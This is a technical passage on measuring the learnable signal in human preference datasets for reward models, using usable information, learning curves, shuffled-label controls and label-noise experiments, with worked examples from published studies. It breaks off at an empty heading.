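In dataset A, a well-trained model assigns the better response a probability of 80 percent. In four out of five pairs, the annotator chose that response, and the PVI is 0.678 bits. In the other fifth of the pairs, the annotator chose the worse response, and the PVI is −1.322 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits.

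PVI depends on the whole dataset the model learned from, so averages over parts of a dataset are easy to misread. Suppose 90 percent of annotators always choose the better response and 10 percent always choose the worse one. A model that doesn't know who labeled each pair will give the minority's choices a probability of 10 percent, and their average PVI will be −2.32 bits. But a model trained only on the minority's labels could extract 1 bit from each of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore use the term "V-information" only for a full dataset, and call the average over a part its mean PVI.

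### Usable information in the five invented datasets

| Dataset | Small model | Small model, annotator's identity added | Larger model that can follow the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, better response 80 percent of the time | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| B, coin flips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, longer response 90 percent of the time | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| D, two groups with opposite preferences | 0 | 1 | 0 |
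| E, a property the small model cannot read | 0 | 0 | up to 1 |

These values assume ideal training with unlimited data. They separate D and E from B only when the developer changes the input or the model. A developer who tested only a small model on the text would see zero for all three and might discard D and E, even though both contain useful information. Checking agreement first would help, since E's kappa of 1 shows that there is something to learn.

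As with agreement, C scores higher than A, because a preference for longer answers is very predictable. To detect this fault, one must test what the model used, for example by measuring how much information remains once length is known.

### Scores of real preference datasets

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) measured usable information in several preference datasets, mostly with T5-base, a small language model from 2019. T5-base extracted 0.117 bits per label from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,000 preferences taken from Reddit. SHP counts one comment as preferred over another if it received more upvotes even though it was posted no earlier. For the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, the paper reports the information in two pieces that add up to 0.116 bits.

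A predictor that assigns 70 percent probability to its choice on every pair, and is right 70 percent of the time, extracts about 0.12 bits per pair. A predictor that assigns 100 percent to the correct response on about 12 percent of pairs, and 50 percent to each response on the rest, gets the same score but is right only about 56 percent of the time. The distribution of PVI values shows which of these the model more closely resembles.

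Both scores are low compared with those on other language tasks. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BERT-base, another small model, extracted about 1.2 of the 1.58 bits in each SNLI label. Preferences are harder to predict partly because people disagree about them, which limits how much any model can extract.

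For UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, Zhang and colleagues report only 0.0247 bits. They describe two tasks, predicting which response won and predicting the text of the preferred response, but do not say which one this figure comes from. Their method averages log-probabilities over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the output. If the output was a one-token label, the score is 0.0247 bits per label, roughly what a predictor with 59 percent accuracy would extract. If the output was the response, the score is per token and comes to about 5 bits for a 200-token answer. It would then measure how much the prompt helps to predict the wording of a good answer, which does not show whether the choice between two answers is learnable.

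The averaging could also affect the score for SHP. If the software counted an end-of-output marker as a second token, the true score per label would be about twice the published one, because the marker is trivial to predict. Running the same code on SHP and a new dataset would avoid this problem when comparing their scores.

Zhang and colleagues consider a dataset learnable if its score exceeds 0.01 bits. A predictor that is right 56 percent of the time reaches that, so passing the test shows only that the labels aren't pure noise for that model.

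### What can distort the estimate

V-information is defined by the best predictor in the family, and a real training run will usually find a worse one. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that training is not guaranteed to find the optimum when the family is a large language model. Faulty training therefore tends to make the estimate too low. A clearly positive score on properly separated test data is good evidence of signal, but a score near zero may only mean that the training went badly.

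Overfitting is the most common fault. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four small models on SNLI for ten epochs (passes through the data). All four had their lowest usable-information scores after the tenth epoch, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models assigned lower probability to the correct labels before they began to choose wrong ones. Developers should therefore stop training when the log loss on a validation set is lowest. The validation pairs should be separate from the final test pairs, because picking the best of many checkpoints on the test pairs would inflate the score by chance.

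Poor calibration can hide strong signal. On dataset A, a model that always assigns the better response a probability of 99 percent gets an estimate of −0.34 bits instead of 0.278. Even at 96 percent, the estimate is barely above zero. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant chosen on validation data. A probability of 99 percent has log-odds of 4.60, and dividing by 3.31 gives 1.39, or 80 percent, which restores the full 0.278 bits. Temperature scaling is worth trying when the estimate is negative but accuracy is good, because it changes the model's confidence without changing which response it favors.

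Too few test pairs make the estimate imprecise. For dataset A, the PVI values have a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives these margins of error:

| Held-out pairs | 95 percent margin of error, in bits |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 |

The margins of error are smaller when the signal is weak, because a calibrated model then keeps its probabilities near 50 percent. About 1,100 pairs are enough to measure a score of 0.01 to within 0.01.

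Xu and colleagues prove a more general limit on the error when the same sample serves for both fitting and measurement. It has one term for the complexity of the family and another for the sample size:

error ≤ 4 × complexity + 2B × √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

N is the number of examples, B is the largest absolute value a log-probability can have, and the limit holds with probability 1 − 2δ. The proof matters because Shannon's information is hard to estimate from samples, but the limit is too loose to help with preference data. With 10,000 pairs, probabilities kept between 1 and 99 percent, and 95 percent confidence, the sample-size term alone is 0.36 bits, which is more than all the usable information in dataset A.

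Too little training data also lowers the score, and the margins in the table don't reflect this. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest training on increasing fractions of the data to see whether the estimate levels off. On SNLI, 80 percent of the training data gave the same result as all of it. If the estimate for a preference dataset is still rising with all the data in use, it shows only what the model can learn from that many labels, and more labels would probably help.

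The training and test pairs must also come from the same source. If a developer trains on one contractor's labels and tests on another's, a low score may reflect a difference between the contractors, so it isn't an estimate of the usable information in either set.

### From a small model to a large one

If one family of predictors contains another, the larger family's conditional V-entropy can't be higher. For balanced labels, the larger family can therefore extract at least as much usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that there is no need to test simpler models separately. With limited data this doesn't always hold in practice, because a larger family overfits more easily, as Xu and colleagues warn.

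The results for UltraFeedback suggest that a small model can miss most of the signal. Zhang and colleagues also used DPO to train Mistral-7B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as T5-base, on this dataset. Its scores favored the chosen response in 72.35 percent of test pairs. A predictor that always assigned a 72 percent probability to the response with the higher score would extract 0.149 bits per label. That is six times the 0.0247 bits T5-base extracted, if that figure is also per label.

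On Anthropic's harmlessness data, Mistral-7B chose the preferred response 72.74 percent of the time, which implies that it extracted at least 0.155 bits per label. If the 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers were a fair guide, the most any model could extract would be between 0.20 and 0.26 bits, and Mistral-7B would be extracting more than half of the available signal. This comparison is rough because the agreement figure covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

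A small model's score is best treated as a minimum. If T5-base extracts 0.1 bits, a larger, properly trained model will very likely extract at least as much. If T5-base extracts nothing, the developer should repeat the test with a model close to the intended reward model. Models of seven or eight billion parameters are now cheap enough to run for this. Frey and Ethayarajh used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by default in a study of more than six million Etsy product listings.

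Their study also shows how much the information machines can use may differ from the information people can use. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over each listing and measured how well the listing's text predicted the decision. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about those decisions than earlier ones, but a human study on the same listings found little or no change in what people could use. Although the data are observational, they are a reason for caution about AI judges. A high score on an AI judge's labels shows that another model can predict the judge, possibly from cues that would not influence a person.

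### Whether models and people find the same pairs hard

PVI is useful for inspecting single pairs only if it is reasonably stable. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that PVI values from different models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI. For BERT-base, values from training runs with different random seeds correlated above 0.85. On CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the difference to CoLA's lower usable information, and they expect correlations near zero for a dataset with none.

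Preference datasets have low scores too, so their PVI values may be similarly unstable. Averaging over several seeds would help. But a high correlation doesn't mean the labels are good. Two perfectly trained models would give identical PVI values on dataset A, because both would assign low probabilities to the same mistaken labels.

PVI correlates weakly with human agreement. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared PVI values from a fine-tuned BERT with the share of five annotators who gave the most common label. The correlation was 0.34 on SNLI and 0.32 on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts. Five votes are a coarse measure of difficulty, so the underlying correlation is probably somewhat stronger. Even so, a low PVI is a poor substitute for asking more annotators.

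The extreme cases are more informative. Zhang and colleagues read the eight pairs with the lowest PVI in Anthropic's harmlessness data and judged three to be mislabeled and three to be ambiguous. In one, a user asks how to steal from a cash register at work. The response recorded as chosen offers a full guide, and the rejected one asks whether the user is trying to get caught and fired. The PVI was −1.921, so the model gave the recorded choice a probability of about 13 percent. Eight pairs are very few, and the researchers did not judge a random sample for comparison. Some randomly chosen pairs would also look ambiguous, because agreement in this dataset is low.

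### The objection that this is already training

These checks are meant to examine the data before training on it, but estimating usable information requires training a model. For a developer who plans to train a reward model anyway, the estimate is little more than that model's validation loss in different units.

Still, the test can come much earlier and cost far less than the main run, and it doesn't require tuning or evaluating the main language model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 10,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each, one pass through the data takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a current data-center GPU can finish in under an hour. The labels would cost at least $10,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more each. A developer can therefore buy a first batch, measure it, and decide whether to order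 the rest.

Converting the loss to bits also makes the result easier to interpret than an accuracy such as 65 percent, because it can be compared with the ceiling implied by annotator agreement. If a model scores 0.07 bits and the ceiling is at least 0.36, the model is missing most of the signal.

A usable-information score does depend on choices about training. Two teams can get different scores from one dataset, even though anyone computing kappa from its labels would get the same 0.36. Teams should therefore report the model, the number of training pairs and the calibration method along with the score.

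### Estimating without fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues replace fine-tuning with prompting. They show a language model a few labeled examples followed by a new input, and record the probability of the correct label. They then repeat this without the inputs. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the in-context PVI. They test it on seven classification datasets with models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using as few as two or three examples per prompt.

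The scores depend considerably on the prompt. The average correlation between scores from different sets of examples was 0.55, and 23 percent of the correlations were below 0.3. When the number of examples changed, the average correlation was 0.44. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in the average score between sets of examples, and they conclude that the estimates are stable. However, the average can stay the same while the scores of individual items change.

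The averages have a further problem. From the accuracy and the mean PVI of correct and incorrect predictions, one can calculate the approximate overall score for the largest model they tested, GPT-3:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean PVI when correct | Mean PVI when wrong | Implied overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 72.4% | 1.16 | −7.68 | −1.3 bits |
| MultiNLI | 73.2% | 2.57 | −3.60 | 0.9 bits |
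| RTE | 74.0% | 1.76 | −4.00 | 0.3 bits |
| SNLI | 67.0% | 2.51 | −4.77 | 0.1 bits |

True V-information can't be negative, so the negative score for CoLA must reflect bad calibration. Scores for correct predictions are also too high: they average 2.57 bits on MultiNLI, though a balanced three-way label contains only 1.58. This can happen only if the model, when prompted without inputs, gives the correct labels a probability far below one third.

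For preference pairs, a developer could avoid that second problem by using the known value of 1 bit instead of running the prompt without inputs. Temperature scaling on a few hundred labels should reduce the overconfidence. Newer models are much better than GPT-3 and can take many more examples, which may also make the scores more stable. Lu and colleagues recommend ordinary PVI for models small enough to fine-tune.

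Even a well-calibrated prompt mostly measures how well the labels match what the model already considers a good answer, because a few examples can't teach a model much. In dataset C, a capable model might keep choosing the better response and score close to zero, although fine-tuning would quickly teach it to choose the longer one.

### Counting how quickly a model learns

Usable information describes a model at the end of training. It does not show whether the model needed 500 labels or 50,000. Description-length methods account for the whole learning process. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) imagine that Alice and Bob both have a dataset's inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train identical models on it, and Alice uses her model's predictions to compress the next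 block. After each block, they retrain on all the labels sent so far. The total length of the message is the sum of the log losses, or the area under the learning curve.

A hypothetical dataset of 8,000 balanced preference labels might give these results:

| Labels sent | Trained on | Loss per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | nothing | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Next 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 |
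| Next 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1,600 |
| Last 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.74 | 2,960 |
| Total | | | 6,460 |

Without learning, the message would take 8,000 bits, so the saving is 1,540 bits, or 0.19 bits per label. The final model's usable information is higher, at 0.26 bits per label. A second dataset could have the same final score but a longer message because its pattern takes more labels to learn.

Perez and colleagues shuffle the data, split it into nine blocks that grow by a constant factor, tune the temperature and average over five random seeds. They can also train several types of model and use the best one for each block, so the result depends less on any single type. Specifying which of ten models to use for each block adds only about 27 bits to the whole message.

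In one experiment, researchers gave a model hints about which paragraphs would help answer a question. The hints helped most at intermediate stages of learning, then helped less as the model improved. Earlier studies had looked only at final performance, and some had concluded that this kind of help made little difference.

Ethayarajh and colleagues object that description length depends on the order of the examples, which makes it unsuitable for measuring a dataset's difficulty. Shuffling the examples and averaging over seeds largely fixes this. The dependence on dataset size is a bigger practical problem, because early labels take more bits to encode and make up a larger share of a small dataset. Comparisons should therefore use the same number of labels from each dataset.

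### Separating structure from noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, split description length into two parts. Their definition considers all programs that can predict the labels within a time limit T, and selects the program P* with the smallest total of

length of the program + log loss on the whole dataset

The length of P*, in bits, is the epiplexity of the labels given the inputs. It measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn. The remaining log loss is the time-bounded entropy, the information that looks random to that observer.

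Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues suggest estimating the structure roughly as the area between the loss curve of an ordinary training run and its final value. In the example of 8,000 labels, the final loss is 0.74, and the area above it is 0.26 × 1,000 + 0.16 × 1,000 + 0.06 × 2,000 = 540 bits. The 6,460-bit message therefore contains about 540 bits of structure and 5,920 bits of apparent noise. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. A stricter method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives smaller values, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

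In one experiment, language models were trained to predict the state of a row of cells after a simple rule had been applied to it 48 times. One rule produced a regular pattern that the models learned almost at once, so it had little epiplexity and little entropy. Another produced results that the models never learned to predict, so it had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A third produced partly predictable results, and its epiplexity was high because the loss kept falling slowly. The regular pattern would have the highest V-information, because its results become fully predictable.

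This difference could help assess preference data. In dataset C, the preference for longer responses is a simple rule, so the loss should drop quickly and epiplexity should be low despite the high usable information. But a quick drop doesn't prove there is a shortcut, because a model that already distinguishes good answers from bad ones could learn the pattern in dataset A just as fast.

Finzi and colleagues criticize V-entropy because it limits the predictor's computation but not the effort of finding that predictor. No practical training run might ever find the best predictor in V. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it applies less to the usual estimates, which come from real training runs with limited data and time.

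Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) examines an approximation that takes less computation and can serve as a training objective. It finds that, for a fixed total, the approximation favors an even spread across the components it measures, but an even spread doesn't guarantee that those components matter for the task. Finzi and colleagues ran their experiments on general training text, chess games and cellular patterns, so their results don't establish how well epiplexity would rank preference datasets.

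## Small training runs as a test of the data

A usable-information score describes one training run on one version of the data. A developer can learn more by changing the data in a known way, retraining, and comparing the results. Three such experiments suit preference data: training on growing subsets, on shuffled labels, and on data with a known share of the labels reversed. A small reward model is enough for all three, but each needs a proper split between training and test pairs.

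### Keeping each prompt on one side

Many datasets contain several pairs for the same prompt. If some of these pairs are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can score well by memorizing the training pairs. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an extreme case involving one of its small classifiers, which predict preferences from a language model's internal activity. The classifier's data contained every pair twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. An early version split these rows at random and reported 84.5 percent accuracy. When both copies of each pair were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was between 56 and 62 percent, depending on the setup.

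Splitting by prompt identifier isn't always enough, because datasets often reuse a prompt under a new identifier. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a study of reward models for translating problems into formal language, no identifier appeared in both training and test data, yet 31.4 percent of test rows repeated a training problem word for word. The overlap raised the overall score by only 0.006. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) compared normalized prompt texts across several public preference datasets and dropped 2,245 of 24,806 evaluation pairs, or 9 percent, because their prompts also appeared elsewhere in the data.

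A simple safeguard is to assign each prompt to the training or test set using a hash, a fixed code computed from the prompt's normalized text. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends this over a random shuffle with a fixed seed, because adding data changes the shuffle without warning and can move old test prompts into training.

Public benchmarks also need to be checked for overlap with the training data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found that its 80,000 training pairs shared some prompts with RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. After the team removed about 3,000 pairs and retrained, scores went up, so overlap doesn't always inflate a result.

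### A learning curve

A learning curve shows how test performance changes with the amount of training data:

1. Set aside test prompts and validation prompts.
2. Draw subsets of the remaining prompts that double in size, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 pairs, each containing the one before.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same model on each subset.
4. Plot log loss and accuracy on the test pairs against the number of training pairs, with each doubling taking up the same width.

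Training on all the smaller subsets takes about as much compute as training on the largest, so the whole learning curve takes roughly as much as two full runs. If the curve is still rising at the largest subset, more labels of the same kind will probably help.

The curve may stay flat at first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of many sizes on labels from a larger reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, every size stayed close to chance. Small subsets also mean fewer training steps, so the researchers tested whether that was the cause. Four passes over the same data did not improve the quality of the responses the reward model selected, but one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

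The threshold of 2,000 is probably not universal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again labeled by a large reward model. They measured how much better the responses became when a small reward model chose among up to 8,192 candidates. The best improvement closely followed

gain = a + b × √(ln M)

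where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This formula has no threshold. It implies that each doubling adds a little less than the last. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons adds 78 percent as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although it takes a hundred times as many new labels.

For the smallest model, the formula fit hardly better than a plain logarithm (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so its exact form matters less than the slow growth. The comparisons came in blocks of 300 per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A dataset with one pair per prompt could have a different curve.

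### A control with shuffled labels

In the second experiment, the developer randomly chooses which response in each training pair counts as chosen, trains as usual, and tests on the real labels. The randomized data have the same prompts and responses as the original, but their labels carry no signal. The difference in test results between the real run and the randomized runs shows what the original labels contributed.

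If a file stores chosen and rejected responses in separate columns, permuting the labels has no effect, so the developer has to swap the two responses in a random half of the rows.

One shuffled run is not enough, because a model trained on random labels may happen to favor long or short answers and so score above or below 50 percent. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 after replacing every preference grade with a random one. The model averaged 53.2 percent on RewardBench, close to chance, but scored 66.8 percent on reasoning and 44.1 percent on a set of difficult chat questions. A developer who looked only at the reasoning score could mistake it for evidence of learning.

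*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shuffled the preference weights among responses to the same prompt, ten times in each of four settings. In every setting, the real weights widened the model's preference for the favored responses more than any of the shuffled weights did. The real weights would come first by chance one time in eleven in a single setting, but would be very unlikely to do so in all four.

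A pretrained model can also rank responses well before it trains on the dataset. *PaTaRM* (2025) compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with one that evaluates responses against written criteria. With half the labels reversed, which is equivalent to shuffling them, the ordinary model fell to chance, while the other kept much of the ranking ability it had before this training. The right baseline for such a model is its score before training, because a comparison with 50 percent would count ability the model already had as signal from the dataset.

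A variant of this control can detect leaks. The developer shuffles the labels before making any copies or splitting the data, then tests on the shuffled labels too. Because these labels are random, accuracy clearly above 50 percent means that copies of training pairs are in the test set. This would have exposed the mirror-image rows. It misses duplicates that were already separate entries in the file, because each gets its own random label.

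### Reversing a known share of labels

In the third experiment, the developer swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of training pairs and trains a model on each version, leaving the test labels unchanged. The results show how much additional random error the dataset could tolerate.

In Dataset A, for example, annotators choose the better response 80 percent of the time. If the developer reverses 10 percent of the labels, the better response is marked as chosen in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of pairs. The better response is still the best guess for every pair, so a model that learns this pattern makes the same choices as before and still matches 80 percent of the original labels. But the information in each label falls from 0.278 to 1 − H(0.74) = 0.173 bits.

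| Labels reversed in dataset A | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on equally noisy labels | Bits per noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.278 |
| 10% | 80% | 74% | 0.173 |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 0.096 |
| 30% | 80% | 62% | 0.042 |
| 40% | 80% | 56% | 0.010 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

These figures assume unlimited training data. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't change when the model becomes less confident but ranks the responses in the same order. Log loss does depend on confidence, but reversing 10 percent of the training labels has little effect on it when it is measured on the original labels. The model gives the better response a probability of 74 percent instead of 80, and still extracts 0.264 bits from each original label. Temperature scaling would bring that back to 0.278.

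Reversing some of the labels reduces the average evidence per label. If a share f of labels is reversed, the tendency for the better response to win is multiplied by 1 − 2f, while the random scatter stays about the same. Learning the pattern equally well then takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2f)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10 percent and about 6 times at 30 percent. Accuracy therefore hardly changes when the dataset is large and has one simple pattern, but it falls when the dataset is small or has many subtle patterns.

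The two accuracy columns apply to different situations. A researcher who deliberately reverses training labels still has the original test labels and sees the first column. A developer who buys a dataset with 30 percent of its labels scrambled will usually take test pairs from the same dataset and see the second column, where the model would appear 62 percent accurate even if it always identified the better response. A published finding that accuracy "survives" 30 percent noise therefore doesn't mean that a developer with noisy data will see high accuracy.

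Reversing labels at random also doesn't test validity. Reversals affect dataset C even less than A, because the preference for length is stronger in C. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that, for certain loss functions, errors don't change the ranking of reward models as long as each kind of label is wrong less than half the time. They also show that a reward with the correct order is enough to improve a language model, even if the reward's scores are otherwise wrong. Both results assume that errors don't depend on the content of the responses. The researchers mention annotators who always favor GPT-4, but a model could recognize GPT-4's style and learn that preference as if it were signal.

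### How many runs

Two training runs on the same data give different results because the random seed sets the starting values of new parameters and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for reasoning, repeated one recipe with different seeds. Scores varied about twice as much as the usual margin of error for its 1,000-question test (3.4 points) would suggest. The project had earlier treated smaller differences as real effects.

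The number of seeds depends on the size of the difference the developer needs to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two versions of a dataset, each version needs about

n = 16 × (spread between seeds / difference)²

runs, where the spread is a standard deviation. If accuracy varies by 1 point between seeds, a 2-point difference takes about 4 runs per version and a 1-point difference about 16. Small samples need slightly more. Three seeds will usually reveal a failed run, but they give only a crude estimate of the spread. For a shuffled control against a dataset with strong signal, three may be plenty. Each run should also use a new random choice of labels to reverse, since that choice is another source of luck.

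Reward models trained with different seeds can have similar accuracy and still score responses differently. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models whose accuracy on familiar data was nearly identical. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) kept the underlying model fixed, trained ten separate scoring layers on the same data, and still found large differences in how strongly they favored one response over another.

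### Shen and colleagues' comparison of datasets

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) made the first systematic attempt to compare preference datasets with experiments like these. They trained models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on four public datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF, and user votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena. They proposed three measures.

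The first measure, effective sample size, comes from learning curves. Each doubling of SafeRLHF raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 percent on average, the largest gain of the four datasets. A model needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95 percent of its final accuracy, compared with 10 to 25 percent of HH-RLHF. Larger models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, more data often didn't help and sometimes hurt, and the best dataset depended on the subject: UltraFeedback for chat, SafeRLHF for safety and HH-RLHF for reasoning.

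The second measure is noise invariance. After reversing 30 percent of the training labels, the researchers calculated what share of its peak accuracy each model kept:

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
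| Llama 2 chat version, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but their measure, the percentage of peak accuracy that a model keeps, exaggerates this invariance. If a model peaks at 70 percent accuracy, random guessing, at 50 percent, would still score 71 percent of the peak. Keeping 90 percent of the peak means falling from 70 to 63 percent accuracy, which loses about a third of the improvement over chance. Keeping 78.9 percent would leave the model only 5 points above chance. A better measure would subtract 50 percentage points from both accuracies before dividing.

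As labels became noisier, the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50 percent, but most of their choices stayed the same. The calculation for dataset A predicts both results. The noise also improved calibration. For UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the models trained on the original labels were overconfident.

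The third measure, information content, is based on how similar the two responses in a pair are. The researchers converted responses to vectors and labeled a pair "high information" if the similarity was below 0.8. At equal dataset size, training on these pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference for the larger ones. This similarity score is therefore a poor guide to which pairs a modern reward model will learn from. It may mostly reflect topic and wording, while a capable model can learn from two answers that are identical except for one wrong number.

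### Other evidence on noisy labels

Noise in preference data seems to harm language models trained directly on it more than these accuracy figures suggest. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to tune models on summaries and dialogue. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which a large reward model scored the tuned model's response above the original model's. Below 30 percent noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, each additional 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped at 45 percent noise, but with completely random labels it made the model worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found that accuracy under DPO falls sharply as more labels are reversed.

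The noise rates in different studies aren't directly comparable. Gao, Alon and Metzler start with labels that always match their judge, so 30 percent noise means 30 percent of labels are wrong. Shen and colleagues reverse labels in data that already contains errors. If 20 percent are already wrong, as in dataset A, reversing 30 percent brings the total to 38 percent, because some reversals correct existing mistakes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a random grade points in the wrong direction three times in seven, so replacing half the labels with random grades reverses about 21 percent of all labels. At that noise level, RewardBench accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.757.

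That study also moved every grade up or down by one step, and accuracy stayed at 0.846. A one-step shift can never reverse a preference between two responses, so the labels kept most of the information a reward model needs. The study nonetheless describes the result as robustness to systematic errors.

Mild label noise occasionally seems to help. *PaTaRM* reports a higher peak score with 10 to 20 percent of labels reversed and suggests that noise disrupts shortcuts. Differences between seeds could also explain the gain, so this result doesn't justify adding noise. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) instead compares public datasets by scoring their pairs with an independent reward model, which often gave the rejected response the higher score. This takes less compute than retraining, but the results depend on the reward model's biases.

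### Wu's corruption experiment

Wu, who ran the swapped-choice experiment on human annotators, also trained 56 reward models on HH-RLHF. The training sets had 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of their labels reversed, or had the labels reversed on particular kinds of pairs. The models were DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five seeds per condition) and Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters, three seeds per condition). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

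With 30 percent of labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61 percent, only 4.5 points below the uncorrupted run. The average reward margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) fell much faster, halving at an estimated 16.3 percent corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma.

Even a perfectly trained model's margin would halve with enough label corruption, because less reliable labels should make a model less confident. In dataset A, the ideal margin falls from 1.39 to 0.69 when 22 percent of labels are reversed, although the model's choices don't change. A calibrated model's margin always halves by the time 25 percent of labels are reversed, so details of training or curve fitting must also have affected Gemma's figure.

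Changes in individual choices are better evidence of damage than changes in accuracy. With 10 percent of labels reversed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it chose a different response from the model trained on uncorrupted labels in 11 percent of test pairs. At 30 percent corruption, it did so in 20 percent of pairs. Most of these changes canceled out in the accuracy figure because some fixed mistakes and others introduced them. Some would have happened with a new seed alone, so the right baseline is the rate at which two uncorrupted runs with different seeds disagree.

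Wu estimates that HH-RLHF already contained 10 to 15 percent noise, based on the 63 percent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. This estimate looks too low. If both groups err independently and at the same rate on every pair, 63 percent agreement implies that about 25 percent of labels are wrong. Reversing 30 percent of the labels would then raise the share of wrong labels to about 40 percent, which makes the small drop in accuracy more impressive.

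#### Close calls and clear ones

Wu also reversed 30 percent of the labels by margin. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Compared with DeBERTa trained on the original labels, DeBERTa made different choices in 40 percent of test pairs after the small-margin reversals and 23 percent after the large-margin ones. Wu concludes that real errors, which tend to fall on pairs with small margins, do more harm than random ones.

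This result is surprising because, in the Bradley-Terry model, the label on a close call is nearly a coin flip. Reversing it should therefore matter little, while reversing the clearest pairs should teach the model the opposite of what people want. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested a kind of noise that mostly affects close calls and found no significant difference from uniform noise at the same rate. But their noise made close calls unpredictable, while Wu reversed all of them, which creates a consistent wrong pattern that a model can learn. Until someone repeats the experiment on other data, a developer shouldn't assume that errors on close calls are either harmless or especially damaging.

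#### Choosing among responses

To see whether corruption affects a reward model's usefulness, Wu used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses and had an uncorrupted reward model judge the picks. With uncorrupted training labels, the picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random response. This improvement shrank as corruption increased and was about zero at 50 percent.

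Every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as n increased. The highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 16 even if the scores are meaningless, so a rising score can't validate a reward model. The judge was an uncorrupted model trained on the same dataset, so the test measures how far the corrupted models departed from it, not whether people would like the responses.

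#### Length preferences learned from noise

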